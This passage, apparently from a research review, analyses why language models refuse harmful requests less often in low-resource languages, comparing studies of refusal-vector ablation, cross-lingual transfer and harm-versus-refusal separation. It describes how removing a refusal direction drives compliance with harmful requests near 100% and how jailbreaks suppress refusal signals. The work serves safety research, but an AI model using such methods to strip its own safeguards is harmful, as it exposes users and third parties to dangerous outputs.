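Ablating the English vector raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 99.8%. The normalised effect is (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753, or about 1.00, so transfer was almost complete. Ablating the Bashkir vector on Bashkir prompts lowered compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, a normalised effect of (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121, or −1.30. The table gives the compliance rate after ablation for each pair of languages, followed by the normalised effect.

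| Source of the vector | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 | 97.7% / 0.81 | 99.1% / 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 93.2% / 0.93 | 95.5% / 0.94 | 89.5% / 0.13 | 96.5% / 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 5.9% / 0.01 | 43.9% / 0.26 | 72.2% / −1.30 | 84.6% / −0.91 |
| Tajik | 33.2% / 0.30 | 71.9% / 0.63 | 88.6% / 0.06 | 92.0% / 0.00 |

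The English vector removed refusals in every language tested, including most of the few the model gave in Bashkir and Tajik, so those refusals depend on much the same direction as English ones. The Belarusian vector also worked well, except on Bashkir, even though the model is much less reliable in Belarusian than in English.

Ablating the Bashkir and Tajik vectors did not raise compliance even in their own languages. Ablating the Bashkir vector made the model refuse more Bashkir requests. Compliance fell by 15.7 points, a drop too large to be chance (the 95% confidence interval for the rate after ablation runs from 68.4% to 76.1%). The Bashkir score of −1.30 exaggerates this drop because compliance had little room to rise. The same drop from a starting rate of 50% would give −0.31.

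Ivanova concludes that vectors from strongly misaligned languages are too weak or noisy to reliably change refusal in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, whose vector raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian (63% of the possible increase) and from 5% to 33% in English. A vector unrelated to refusal would be unlikely to do that. The Tajik vector seems to capture the shared direction, though poorly, while the Bashkir vector shows little sign of it.

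When Ivanova added the English vector, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This suggests that Yoruba is not a special case, though the evidence comes from only one model and three more languages.

### Do the vectors point the same way?

Wang and colleagues found that refusal vectors from different languages were roughly parallel, which they use to explain transfer between languages. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was highest around the layer where each vector worked best, near layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B.

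If two languages have parallel refusal vectors, removing one also removes the other, so the effect transfers between those languages. But parallel vectors are harder to find in languages with less text. The English vector in Ivanova's data came from layer 30, and only the Belarusian vector closely matched it at that layer. The Bashkir vector was almost at right angles to it (similarity about −0.01). Bashkir matched best at about layers 35 to 40, and Tajik matched best, though more weakly, at about layers 20 to 25. A comparison at a single layer can therefore miss some of the similarity. It is also unclear whether the model uses a match at a different layer.

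Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that the refusal directions for four African languages had little similarity to the English one. They translated questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety dataset, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table gives each direction's similarity to the English one at layer 16.

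| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Only Swahili on Llama comes close to the English direction. Even there, the part of the Swahili vector that lies along the English one is 27% as long as the English vector, partly because the Swahili vector is shorter overall. Similarity to English changed little when the native speakers rewrote the prompts to fit local culture. For Swahili on Llama, for example, it was 0.46 with both the literal and the rewritten prompts. An unfamiliar cultural setting therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the mismatch.

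Oppong's team treats these results as evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these four languages. But Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest that layer 16 may be the wrong layer to examine in some of them. Oppong's team also reports no ablation experiments, and similarity alone is an imperfect guide to what a vector does. Ivanova notes that some vectors nearly at right angles to the English one still changed compliance substantially. The clearest example is the Tajik vector's effect on Belarusian.

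### More than one direction

Researchers in all these experiments looked for one direction in each language, but English refusal seems to involve several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector instead of averaging activations. They adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Then they searched for sets of such vectors at right angles to each other.

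In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five in which mixtures of the vectors also controlled refusal. The mixtures take the form

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅b₅, with no aᵢ below zero,

where b₁ to b₅ are the vectors. These mixtures fill a region called a cone. The rule against negative amounts ensures that no vector works against the others.

The vectors in a cone may not represent separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger's team ablated one of two refusal directions at right angles, the other also weakened in later layers, because the layers mix information in ways that don't preserve right angles. The team therefore used a stricter test, which required that ablating one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly passed this test and still affected refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals,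 and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual difference-in-means direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and because a request was too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. So the usual single direction controls refusal well, but it doesn't capture the whole mechanism.

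If English refusal uses several directions, some may carry over to other languages and others may not. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested this in 18 languages with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the multilingual model Aya Expanse. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with a harmless version that changed only the harmful phrase, which largely avoids differences in style between the two sets.

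They fitted a cone of five directions and measured how much higher harmful prompts scored than harmless ones along each direction. The table shows these margins for the first direction.

| Model | English | Other languages, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The other four directions had margins near or below zero outside English. In Aya, for example, harmful prompts in Japanese and Korean scored lower than harmless ones along the second direction. Ifebi's team concluded that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional, and that strengthening the secondary directions could make models less safe outside English.

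This conclusion depends heavily on the method. The margin along a direction is essentially its dot product with the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Each language has only one such difference vector, so if the first direction lines up with it, directions at right angles to the first have little or no margin. The team also started the first direction from an English refusal vector and trained every direction to separate prompts in the other languages, so the first direction's cross-language margin is partly a result of the fitting.

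Ifebi and colleagues worked from stored activations and did not remove the secondary directions to test their effect. Wollschläger and colleagues did this in English and found that directions at right angles to the usual one could still control refusal. The same might be true in Japanese or Arabic. The cone results support the view that one direction carries over between languages but don't establish that it is the only one.

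Even the first direction had margins near zero in Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese and Swahili. The Swahili result for Llama conflicts with Oppong's, in which Swahili was the one language that matched English. The two teams used different prompts and possibly different layers. Without matched pairs, a difference in style between harmful and harmless prompts that appears in both languages could also make their vectors look more alike.

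### A shared mechanism that some prompts don't activate

Ablation can show that refusals in different languages depend on the same direction, but not that harmful requests in each language reliably trigger refusal, because it affects only requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Before ablation, Gemma refused 43% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and removing the English refusal vector eliminated about 70% of those refusals. Most of Gemma's Yoruba refusals therefore depend on a direction that English refusals also use, but this doesn't explain why Gemma answered the other 57% of these requests.

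Before computing each vector, Wang and colleagues dropped every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score. This makes sense if the aim is to find what produces refusals, but it means that each vector represents the difference between harmless prompts and harmful prompts that the model was about to refuse. The parallel vectors therefore show only that the model represents refused prompts similarly across languages. It might represent the harmful prompts it answers quite differently.

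Oppong and colleagues defined their vectors as averages over all the harmful prompts, whether or not the model would have refused them, which may partly explain why they found so little similarity. If a model answers most harmful requests in Hausa, its average activation on them mainly reflects cases where it did not refuse. Both results could be right if refused requests look alike across languages but harmful requests in general look much less alike.

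The same filter could explain why vectors from some languages are so poor. It removes few prompts in English but most in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues list 260 harmful training prompts per language in their version of PolyRefuse. If Ivanova's Tajik set is the same size, and the filter kept roughly the 8% of prompts that the model usually refuses, the Tajik vector was computed from about 20 harmful prompts instead of 128. Aziz's team found that vectors computed from a handful of examples in a low-resource language usually separated harmful from harmless prompts less well than the high-resource vector did, but improved with more examples. Some transfers may therefore have failed because the vector was poorly estimated, even if the model has a usable refusal direction in that language.

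The term "safety-aligned" creates a related problem. Wang and colleagues define it by behaviour, so their main claim is that wherever refusal works, it works through the same direction. This is informative, since German refusals could have depended on a separate direction. But the claim does not cover the languages in which refusal fails, which most need explaining.

The boundary between aligned and misaligned languages is also imprecise. Wang's team highlight compliance rates above 10%, and Ivanova treats that figure as the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in German (13.5%), Chinese (14.9%), Thai (21.0%) and Belarusian (24.7%), yet the vectors from all four languages transferred well. Ivanova therefore describes universality as a matter of degree, which fits the results better than a division into two groups.

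Adding the refusal vector is more informative about the requests that a model answers, because it can turn those answers into refusals. Adding the English vector cut compliance by about half in each of the three worst cases: Yoruba on Gemma, and Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen. So in each of these languages, the model can refuse many of the requests that it normally answers. Aziz and colleagues also restored refusal in low-resource languages by adding their pooled vector, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

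Wang and colleagues found something similar within single languages. For German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, none of which is low-resource, they computed the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that a model answered and harmful prompts that it refused. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of the answered prompts, each model refused at least 75% of them in every language. Even where refusal usually works, some harmful prompts don't activate it, and a fairly simple shift in the activations is enough to change that.

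Ifebi and colleagues describe failures in low-resource languages as a case of "starving" the refusal direction of input while the refusal mechanism stays intact. The results of adding the refusal vector fit that description, but they don't show why the input is missing. Adding the vector also makes models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal produced this way in Tajik isn't evidence that the model had detected harm in the request.

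## How well models separate harmful from harmless requests in each language

The simplest explanation of the unevenness is that models don't detect harmful requests in some languages. A model trained on little Yoruba text might produce activations for a dangerous request that are much like those for a recipe request, so nothing would trigger a refusal.

Researchers can check whether a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests form separate groups in languages where refusal works and overlap in languages where it fails. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap and concluded that weak separation is a key cause of the failures. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests remain fairly easy to tell from harmless ones in most of the 23 languages they tested. Much of this disagreement comes from how the teams measured separation.

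### Four measures of separation

The silhouette score compares distances. For the activation of one harmful request, let a be its average distance from the other harmful requests and b its average distance from the harmless ones. Its score is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

and researchers average s over all the requests, harmful and harmless. A score near 1 means two tight groups that lie far apart. A score near 0 usually means that the groups overlap, and a negative score means that requests tend to lie closer to the other group than to their own. The distances normally include every dimension, so differences in topic or length affect the score too.

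AUC here is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if every request in a language scores four points lower than its English version, the AUC is the same in both languages.

Oppong and colleagues use the signed retained component. They subtract the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one, both in English, which gives r(en), and in another language, which gives r(x). Then

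retained component = 100% × (r(x)·r(en)) / (r(en)·r(en)).

This measure is the average score of harmful requests along the English direction minus the average score of harmless ones, as a percentage of the same difference in English. It is negative if harmful requests score lower on average. It doesn't account for how widely individual scores vary around their averages.

Principal angles compare the directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in different languages. Each language has a small set of these directions, which spans a subspace, such as a line or a plane. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one language's subspace and any direction in the other's. At 0° the subspaces share a direction, and at 90° every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The angle doesn't measure how well the requests separate, because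 a model could separate them perfectly in both languages along perpendicular directions.

The table applies the first three measures to invented scores for three harmless and three harmful requests.

| Invented case | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Silhouette | AUC | Retained component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Shifted language | −4, −2, 0 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 100% |
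| Compressed language | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 17% |
| Overlapping language | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | −0.20 | 0.67 | 17% |

In the shifted language, all three measures are the same as in English, but a model that refused only requests scoring above 5 would answer two of the three harmful requests. In the compressed language, harmful requests are as easy to pick out as in English and the silhouette score is higher, but the retained component falls to 17%. The retained component is also 17% in the overlapping language, where many harmful requests score lower than harmless ones. A low retained component therefore doesn't show that a model confuses harmful and harmless requests.

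### Evidence that separation is weaker outside English

Wang and colleagues calculated silhouette scores for five languages at the layer that supplied each model's refusal vector.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

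English has the highest score in every model, though its lead in Gemma is small. The team also plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English and less distinct ones in the other languages, especially in Llama. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones, which the team took as a sign that the models struggled to classify them.

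The position of the answered requests is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues chose this layer because a direction there controls refusal, so requests the model is about to refuse should look different there from requests it is about to answer, even if it has recognised both as harmful. They accept that a model has to identify harm before it refuses, and they describe their measurements as downstream of that step.

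Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared pretrained models with versions of the same models further trained on human preferences. They used 5,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in each of four languages and took activations from the final layer. The table shows silhouette scores before and after preference training, computed from the ten directions along which the activations varied most.

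| Model | English | German | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.14 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 → 0.32 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.23 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.24 → 0.18 |

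Safety training increased the separation between toxic and harmless sentences far more in English than in the other languages, and in both Gemma models it reduced the separation in Hindi. In a harder test, each harmless sentence was a lightly edited toxic one, often with only a word or two changed. Llama-2 still separated the English pairs, but neither version clearly separated the Hindi ones.

These results are better evidence about toxicity than about refusal, because a toxic sentence isn't a request and a model may have no reason to refuse it. After training, Gemma-2's score in Chinese was 0.02, yet the model complied with only about 3% of the harmful Chinese requests in PolyRefuse. Before training, four of the five models in the table separated Hindi sentences better than English ones, which is hard to explain unless the Hindi sentences were easier to classify. None of the four languages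 is low-resource.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) examines low-resource languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The activations of harmful prompts in these languages lay much closer to those of harmless prompts than the activations of harmful English prompts did. The size of this shortfall in separation correlated strongly with how often attacks succeeded. The correlation supports the weak-separation explanation, but some of the causation could run the other way. If being about to refuse moves a prompt's activation away from the harmless region, languages with more refusals will show more separation.

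### Four African languages

The lowest figures come from Oppong and colleagues, who calculated the retained component at layer 16 of three models. The table gives their results for the literal translations.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

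Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and Swahili on Llama is again the exception. Six values are negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average along the English direction than harmless ones.

But the harmless prompts came from a different dataset in almost every language. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a corpus of sentences paired with English translations, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. The harmful prompts were versions of the same English questions in every language. Each difference vector therefore combines two things:

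r(x) = effect of harmfulness + effect of the other differences between the two datasets.

Suppose the effect of harmfulness is identical in English and Hausa and has length 1, while the dataset effects have length 3 and are at right angles to it and to each other. Then r(x)·r(en) = 1 and r(en)·r(en) = 1 + 9 = 10, so the retained component is only 10% even though harmfulness has the same effect in both languages. The real effects may be larger or smaller, but a result below 10% doesn't show that the model represents harm differently in Hausa.

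The team also trained a probe on English prompts and applied it to harmful prompts in the four languages. In English it separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly. In Hausa and Twi it often gave harmful prompts a low probability of being unsafe. Its confidence that harmful prompts were unsafe was much higher for Swahili on Llama. It was also raised for Swahili on Mistral, even though the retained component there was negative, so the two measures don't always agree. Average confidence on harmful prompts is also a poor measure of separation, because if all prompts in a language shift toward the safe side, confidence falls even when harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

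Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that heavy token splitting may distort the Amharic measurements before any safety processing begins. Native speakers who read the models' answers found that Mistral often produced strings in Amharic that weren't words. Mistral probably didn't understand those requests well enough to recognise anything harmful in them, which is the simplest form of the weak-separation explanation.

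### Matched prompts and angles near 90 degrees

Ifebi and colleagues used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, which avoid most differences in style. In one pair, a letter inciting violence becomes a letter encouraging peace. They sorted the languages into four tiers that they defined themselves. The lowest tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, and the next tier up includes Swahili.

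For each language and layer, the researchers trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and used the probes' weights to define a harmfulness subspace. They then measured silhouette scores inside this subspace, which leaves out most of the variation unrelated to harmfulness. The scores were high in the top two tiers and fell from the third tier down. In Guaraní they were close to zero or negative at every layer in all three models. Swahili scored well below the rest of its tier. The differences between tiers were present by the middle layers, and later layers didn't reduce them.

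The first principal angle between a language's harmfulness subspace and the English one was between 40° and 65° for top-tier languages, depending on the model, and between about 85° and 90° for bottom-tier languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that languages don't share a universal harmfulness subspace.

The silhouette scores are good evidence that separation gets worse. The angles are harder to interpret, because even the top tier, where refusal mostly works, is far from 0°. Part of that distance may be noise. With 770 prompts per language and more than 3,500 dimensions, many quite different sets of probe weights could separate the same prompts equally well, so even two probes trained on English might be far apart. Measuring the angle between probes trained on two halves of the English data would show how much of the 40° to 65° is due to language. In the bottom tier, 85° to 90° is close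 to what unrelated directions would give, but the languages could still share a direction if the probes estimated it poorly enough.

### Do the silhouette scores predict which languages fail?

In the silhouette scores that Wang and colleagues reported, Llama separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. This is the opposite of what we would expect if weak separation caused the failures. Qwen also scored higher in Yoruba than in German, Thai or Chinese, and it too was least safe in Yoruba.

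Across the five languages, the correlation between silhouette score and compliance rate is approximately zero in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma it is strongly negative (−0.94), as the explanation predicts, but almost all of the correlation comes from Yoruba. Five languages are too few to provide strong evidence for or against the explanation, but the scores can't explain the worst failure in two of the three models.

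Yoruba gets a moderate silhouette score even though its harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful requests forming a compact cluster that lies too close to the harmless one, since the score rewards compactness as well as distance.

The arithmetic allows this, but "compact" could describe two different situations, which AUC can distinguish and the silhouette score can't. If both clusters have shrunk, Yoruba is like the compressed language in the invented example, where every harmful request still scores above every harmless one. The activations then still reflect harm, though the difference is small. Alternatively, a tight harmful cluster could sit in the middle of a loose harmless one. This arrangement can produce a silhouette score above 0.3 even when the two clusters have the same centre and no single direction separates them.

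### Evidence that models still represent the harm

Aziz and colleagues calculated AUC for all 23 languages in their extended PolyRefuse along a single direction pooled from ten high-resource languages. In each model, they used the layer where removing this direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so each AUC covers 286,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request.

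Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. In several cases the model separated harmful from harmless requests well along this direction but refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful ones. No low-resource prompts were used to find the direction, so it can't have fitted quirks of the Khmer or Sinhala data. Errors in judging refusals can't affect the AUC either, because the only labels it uses are the benchmark's labels of harmful and harmless.

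Yoruba was among these languages. If its harmful requests sat in the middle of the harmless ones, no direction would give an AUC far above 0.5. The two clusters must therefore be offset from each other, so the compact-cluster reply is more about the size of the harm signal than about overlap.

The team then trained classifiers that combined ten directions from the high-resource languages, adding a few labelled examples from one low-resource language. They measured performance with F1, which balances missed harmful requests against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For Gemma, the classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.98 on Swahili with nearly every choice of low-resource language for the extra examples. For Llama, most classifiers did poorly on Burmese. In every model, a random direction given the same examples did worse than the ten directions. So the separation depends on something in the high-resource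 activations, and how well it works varies considerably between models.

Both the direction and the tests came from PolyRefuse, so Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts from other sources, including MultiJail and IndoSafety. IndoSafety is a set of prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The table shows the best balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Guessing scores 0.5.

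| Model | MultiJail | IndoSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Qwen reached 0.89 on IndoSafety. Llama did much worse than the other two, which suggests that its harm signal really is weaker or less consistent on unfamiliar prompts. The classifiers had most difficulty with leaks of private information, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, and did better on direct requests for help with malicious acts. The harm in the first three categories, as in the bleach and ammonia example, often depends on more than a few alarming words, so good separation on blunt requests may not carry over to them.

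Ifebi and colleagues also calculated AUC, using a separate probe for each language. They trained each probe on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every prompt. In all three models, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on for languages in the top three tiers. These tiers include Swahili, in which Qwen and Aya complied with about 95% of the harmful requests. Because the team matched the prompts, differences in style can't account for much of the high AUC. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUC fell close to chance in the late layers.

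So in Swahili, at least, failure to detect harm is a poor explanation for most of the failures to refuse. But a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can detect. There is stronger evidence that models use the direction Aziz and colleagues computed, because removing it reduces refusal in high-resource languages. Qwen may not use it in the same way in Amharic, though. It refused only about 5% of Amharic requests, whether harmful or harmless, even though the two kinds separated far better than chance along this direction.

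### Why the results conflict

The table compares how four of the teams measured separation.

| Study | Direction | Token | Layer | Prompts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Near the end of the prompt | Source of the refusal vector | Safety benchmarks and Alpaca | Silhouette score |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | Last | 16 | Do-Not-Answer and varying harmless sets | Retained component |
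| Aziz and colleagues | Ten high-resource languages | Last | 10, 15 or 20 | Safety benchmarks and Alpaca | AUC |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Separate probe per language | Last | All | Matched pairs | AUC and principal angle |

All four studies took activations at or near the end of the prompt, so the choice of token probably explains little. The other differences matter more, and which one matters most depends on which two studies are compared.

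Wang et al. and Aziz et al. used the same three models, similar prompts and nearby layers. Their results differ mainly because a silhouette score based on every dimension can be low even when AUC is high. In a simplified example, requests vary independently along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along each, and harmfulness moves a request by 4 units along one of them. Two requests of the same kind are then about √200 = 14.1 units apart, and two requests of different kinds about √216 = 14.7. The silhouette score is (14.7 − 14.1)/14.7, or about 0.04, which looks like almost complete overlap, but AUC along the harmfulness direction is 0.998. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and don't vary so evenly, but the example shows that both teams' measurements could be correct. Separation along the single direction is more relevant to refusal, because ablation shows that refusal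 depends on that direction.

The results of Aziz and colleagues conflict more sharply with those of Oppong and colleagues. For Amharic on Llama, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones along the English direction, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts usually scored higher along a direction that is partly English. The difference in layer might explain this for Llama (16 against 10) but hardly for Qwen (16 against 15), where Amharic and Swahili also had slightly negative retained components. The more likely cause is a difference in the harmless prompts. In PolyRefuse they are translations of the same instructions in every language, while Oppong and colleagues used different sources for different languages.

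PolyRefuse uses the same instructions in every language, but its harmful and harmless prompts still differ in topic and style. A direction that tracked those differences would separate the two sets in any language the model could partly read, even if the direction didn't represent harm. So the AUC figures from PolyRefuse probably overstate harm recognition, while the retained components probably understate it.

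The matched pairs avoid both problems and still give high AUC outside the bottom tier. But each probe was trained on the same language it was tested on, so these results show that the activations contain information about harm, not that this information lies along the direction refusal depends on. The large principal angles are only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a probe and a difference in means can give very different directions even on identical data. A probe gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons, and a difference in means doesn't.

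Results also depend on which layer researchers examine. Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured how much information individual features carry about harm in eight languages and found almost none in the early layers. Llama had a few peaks in the middle layers, but Qwen and Gemma had none. Ifebi and colleagues' probes could recognise harmful prompts in much earlier layers, presumably because a probe can combine weak evidence from thousands of dimensions. A direction from other languages should transfer best in the intermediate layers, which Yang, Liu and colleagues also found to be organised more by meaning than by language (*LASA*, 2026). Aziz's team used roughly those layers. Measurements in the final layers, like those of Verma and Bharadwaj, are more likely to reflect the reply the model is about to give.

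### Yoruba and Zulu

Weak separation is most plausible for the languages with the least text, and the evidence conflicts most directly for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues found that AUC stayed far above chance in every low-resource language, including Yoruba. But the Yoruba probes trained by Ifebi and colleagues did little better than chance in the late layers, and harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts barely separated along the main direction of the team's refusal cone. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the representation of harm itself collapses in the lowest tier, so repairs would have to improve the recognition of harm.

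The two results may come from different layers, if the signal exists in the middle layers and fades later. Another possibility is that the models can distinguish a Yoruba request about crime from one about cooking, but not a harmful request from a closely matched harmless one. Their recognition of harm would then still be weak, and an AUC based on unmatched prompts would overstate it.

Machine translation errors could also contribute. Each pair differs by only a few words, so if the translation garbles them, the harmful and harmless versions may mean nearly the same thing, and no model could separate them. Even in French, one of the benchmark's prompts has "violence or harm" translated as "violence or violence". Errors are likely to be more common in Yoruba and Zulu, and to matter more here than in PolyRefuse, where whole requests differ.

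Gemma refused 67% of harmful Yoruba requests and 30% of harmless ones, so it extracted some relevant information from them. Scoring the matched Yoruba pairs at the middle layers, along the direction derived from the high-resource languages, would show how much of that information concerns harm and how much concerns topic. The test would be fairer if native speakers corrected the pairs first.

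## Why a request recognised as harmful can still be answered

Qwen complies with about 95% of harmful Swahili requests in the matched-pair tests, yet a probe on its activations can distinguish most of those requests from harmless ones. One explanation is that the model refuses only when the harm signal is strong enough, and a Swahili request produces a weaker signal than its English version. The signal would then be strong enough for the probe to detect but too weak to trigger a refusal. This is only possible if detecting harm and refusing are separate steps in the model.

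### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that refusal depends heavily on the fixed tokens that follow the user's request at the end of the prompt. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in versions of Llama and Qwen.

Researchers formed two reference clusters from requests that a model handled correctly, one of harmful requests it refused and one of harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster the requests it handled incorrectly were closer to.

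| Position | Harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Last token of the prompt | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflected what the model was about to do. The team also looked at neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request tracked harmfulness in every model.

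Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this reading could be mistaken, because the closing tokens might also represent harm and the model might have misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. The clusters can't rule this out, so the team used steering.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so these two are probably related, but only slightly. Adding either direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusal alone what each direction represents.

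To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the team appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the model usually answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

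When asked whether a harmful request is harmful, the model usually answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No", although it should have made "Certainly" more likely if it strengthened the model's recognition of harm. The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model toward negative words, whatever the question.

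When the team posted a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" is a direct answer here and that a real refusal would decline to answer. The team replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work at a shallow level by triggering refusal words. This casts more doubt on the name than on the main result, since the two directions still had opposite effects on the same question.

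Zhao and colleagues also studied models retrained to comply with harmful instructions. The retraining reversed the models' behaviour but barely changed the harmfulness signal. Some jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past safety training, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, at least after retraining or when given a jailbreak prompt. The later paper *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

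### The same separation in Indian languages

Translation is a different kind of change from retraining or a jailbreak. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the same separation in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and translated both into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

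In the middle layers of the network, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, and it grew much larger toward the output. The model therefore has to convert the harm signal into a refusal signal, and that conversion could work better in some languages than in others.

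The harm signal was also weaker in the Indian languages, where the difference between the harmful and harmless means had a length of 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English. Multiplying the ratio of the lengths by the cosine similarity gives a retained component of about 53% to 60%. This is far higher than most values Oppong and colleagues found for African languages, but dataset differences affected their values, and matched twins avoid these differences. Sarvam's developers also built the model for the Indian languages, so the result may not extend to languages with little text in a model's training data.

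### How a high AUC can coexist with few refusals

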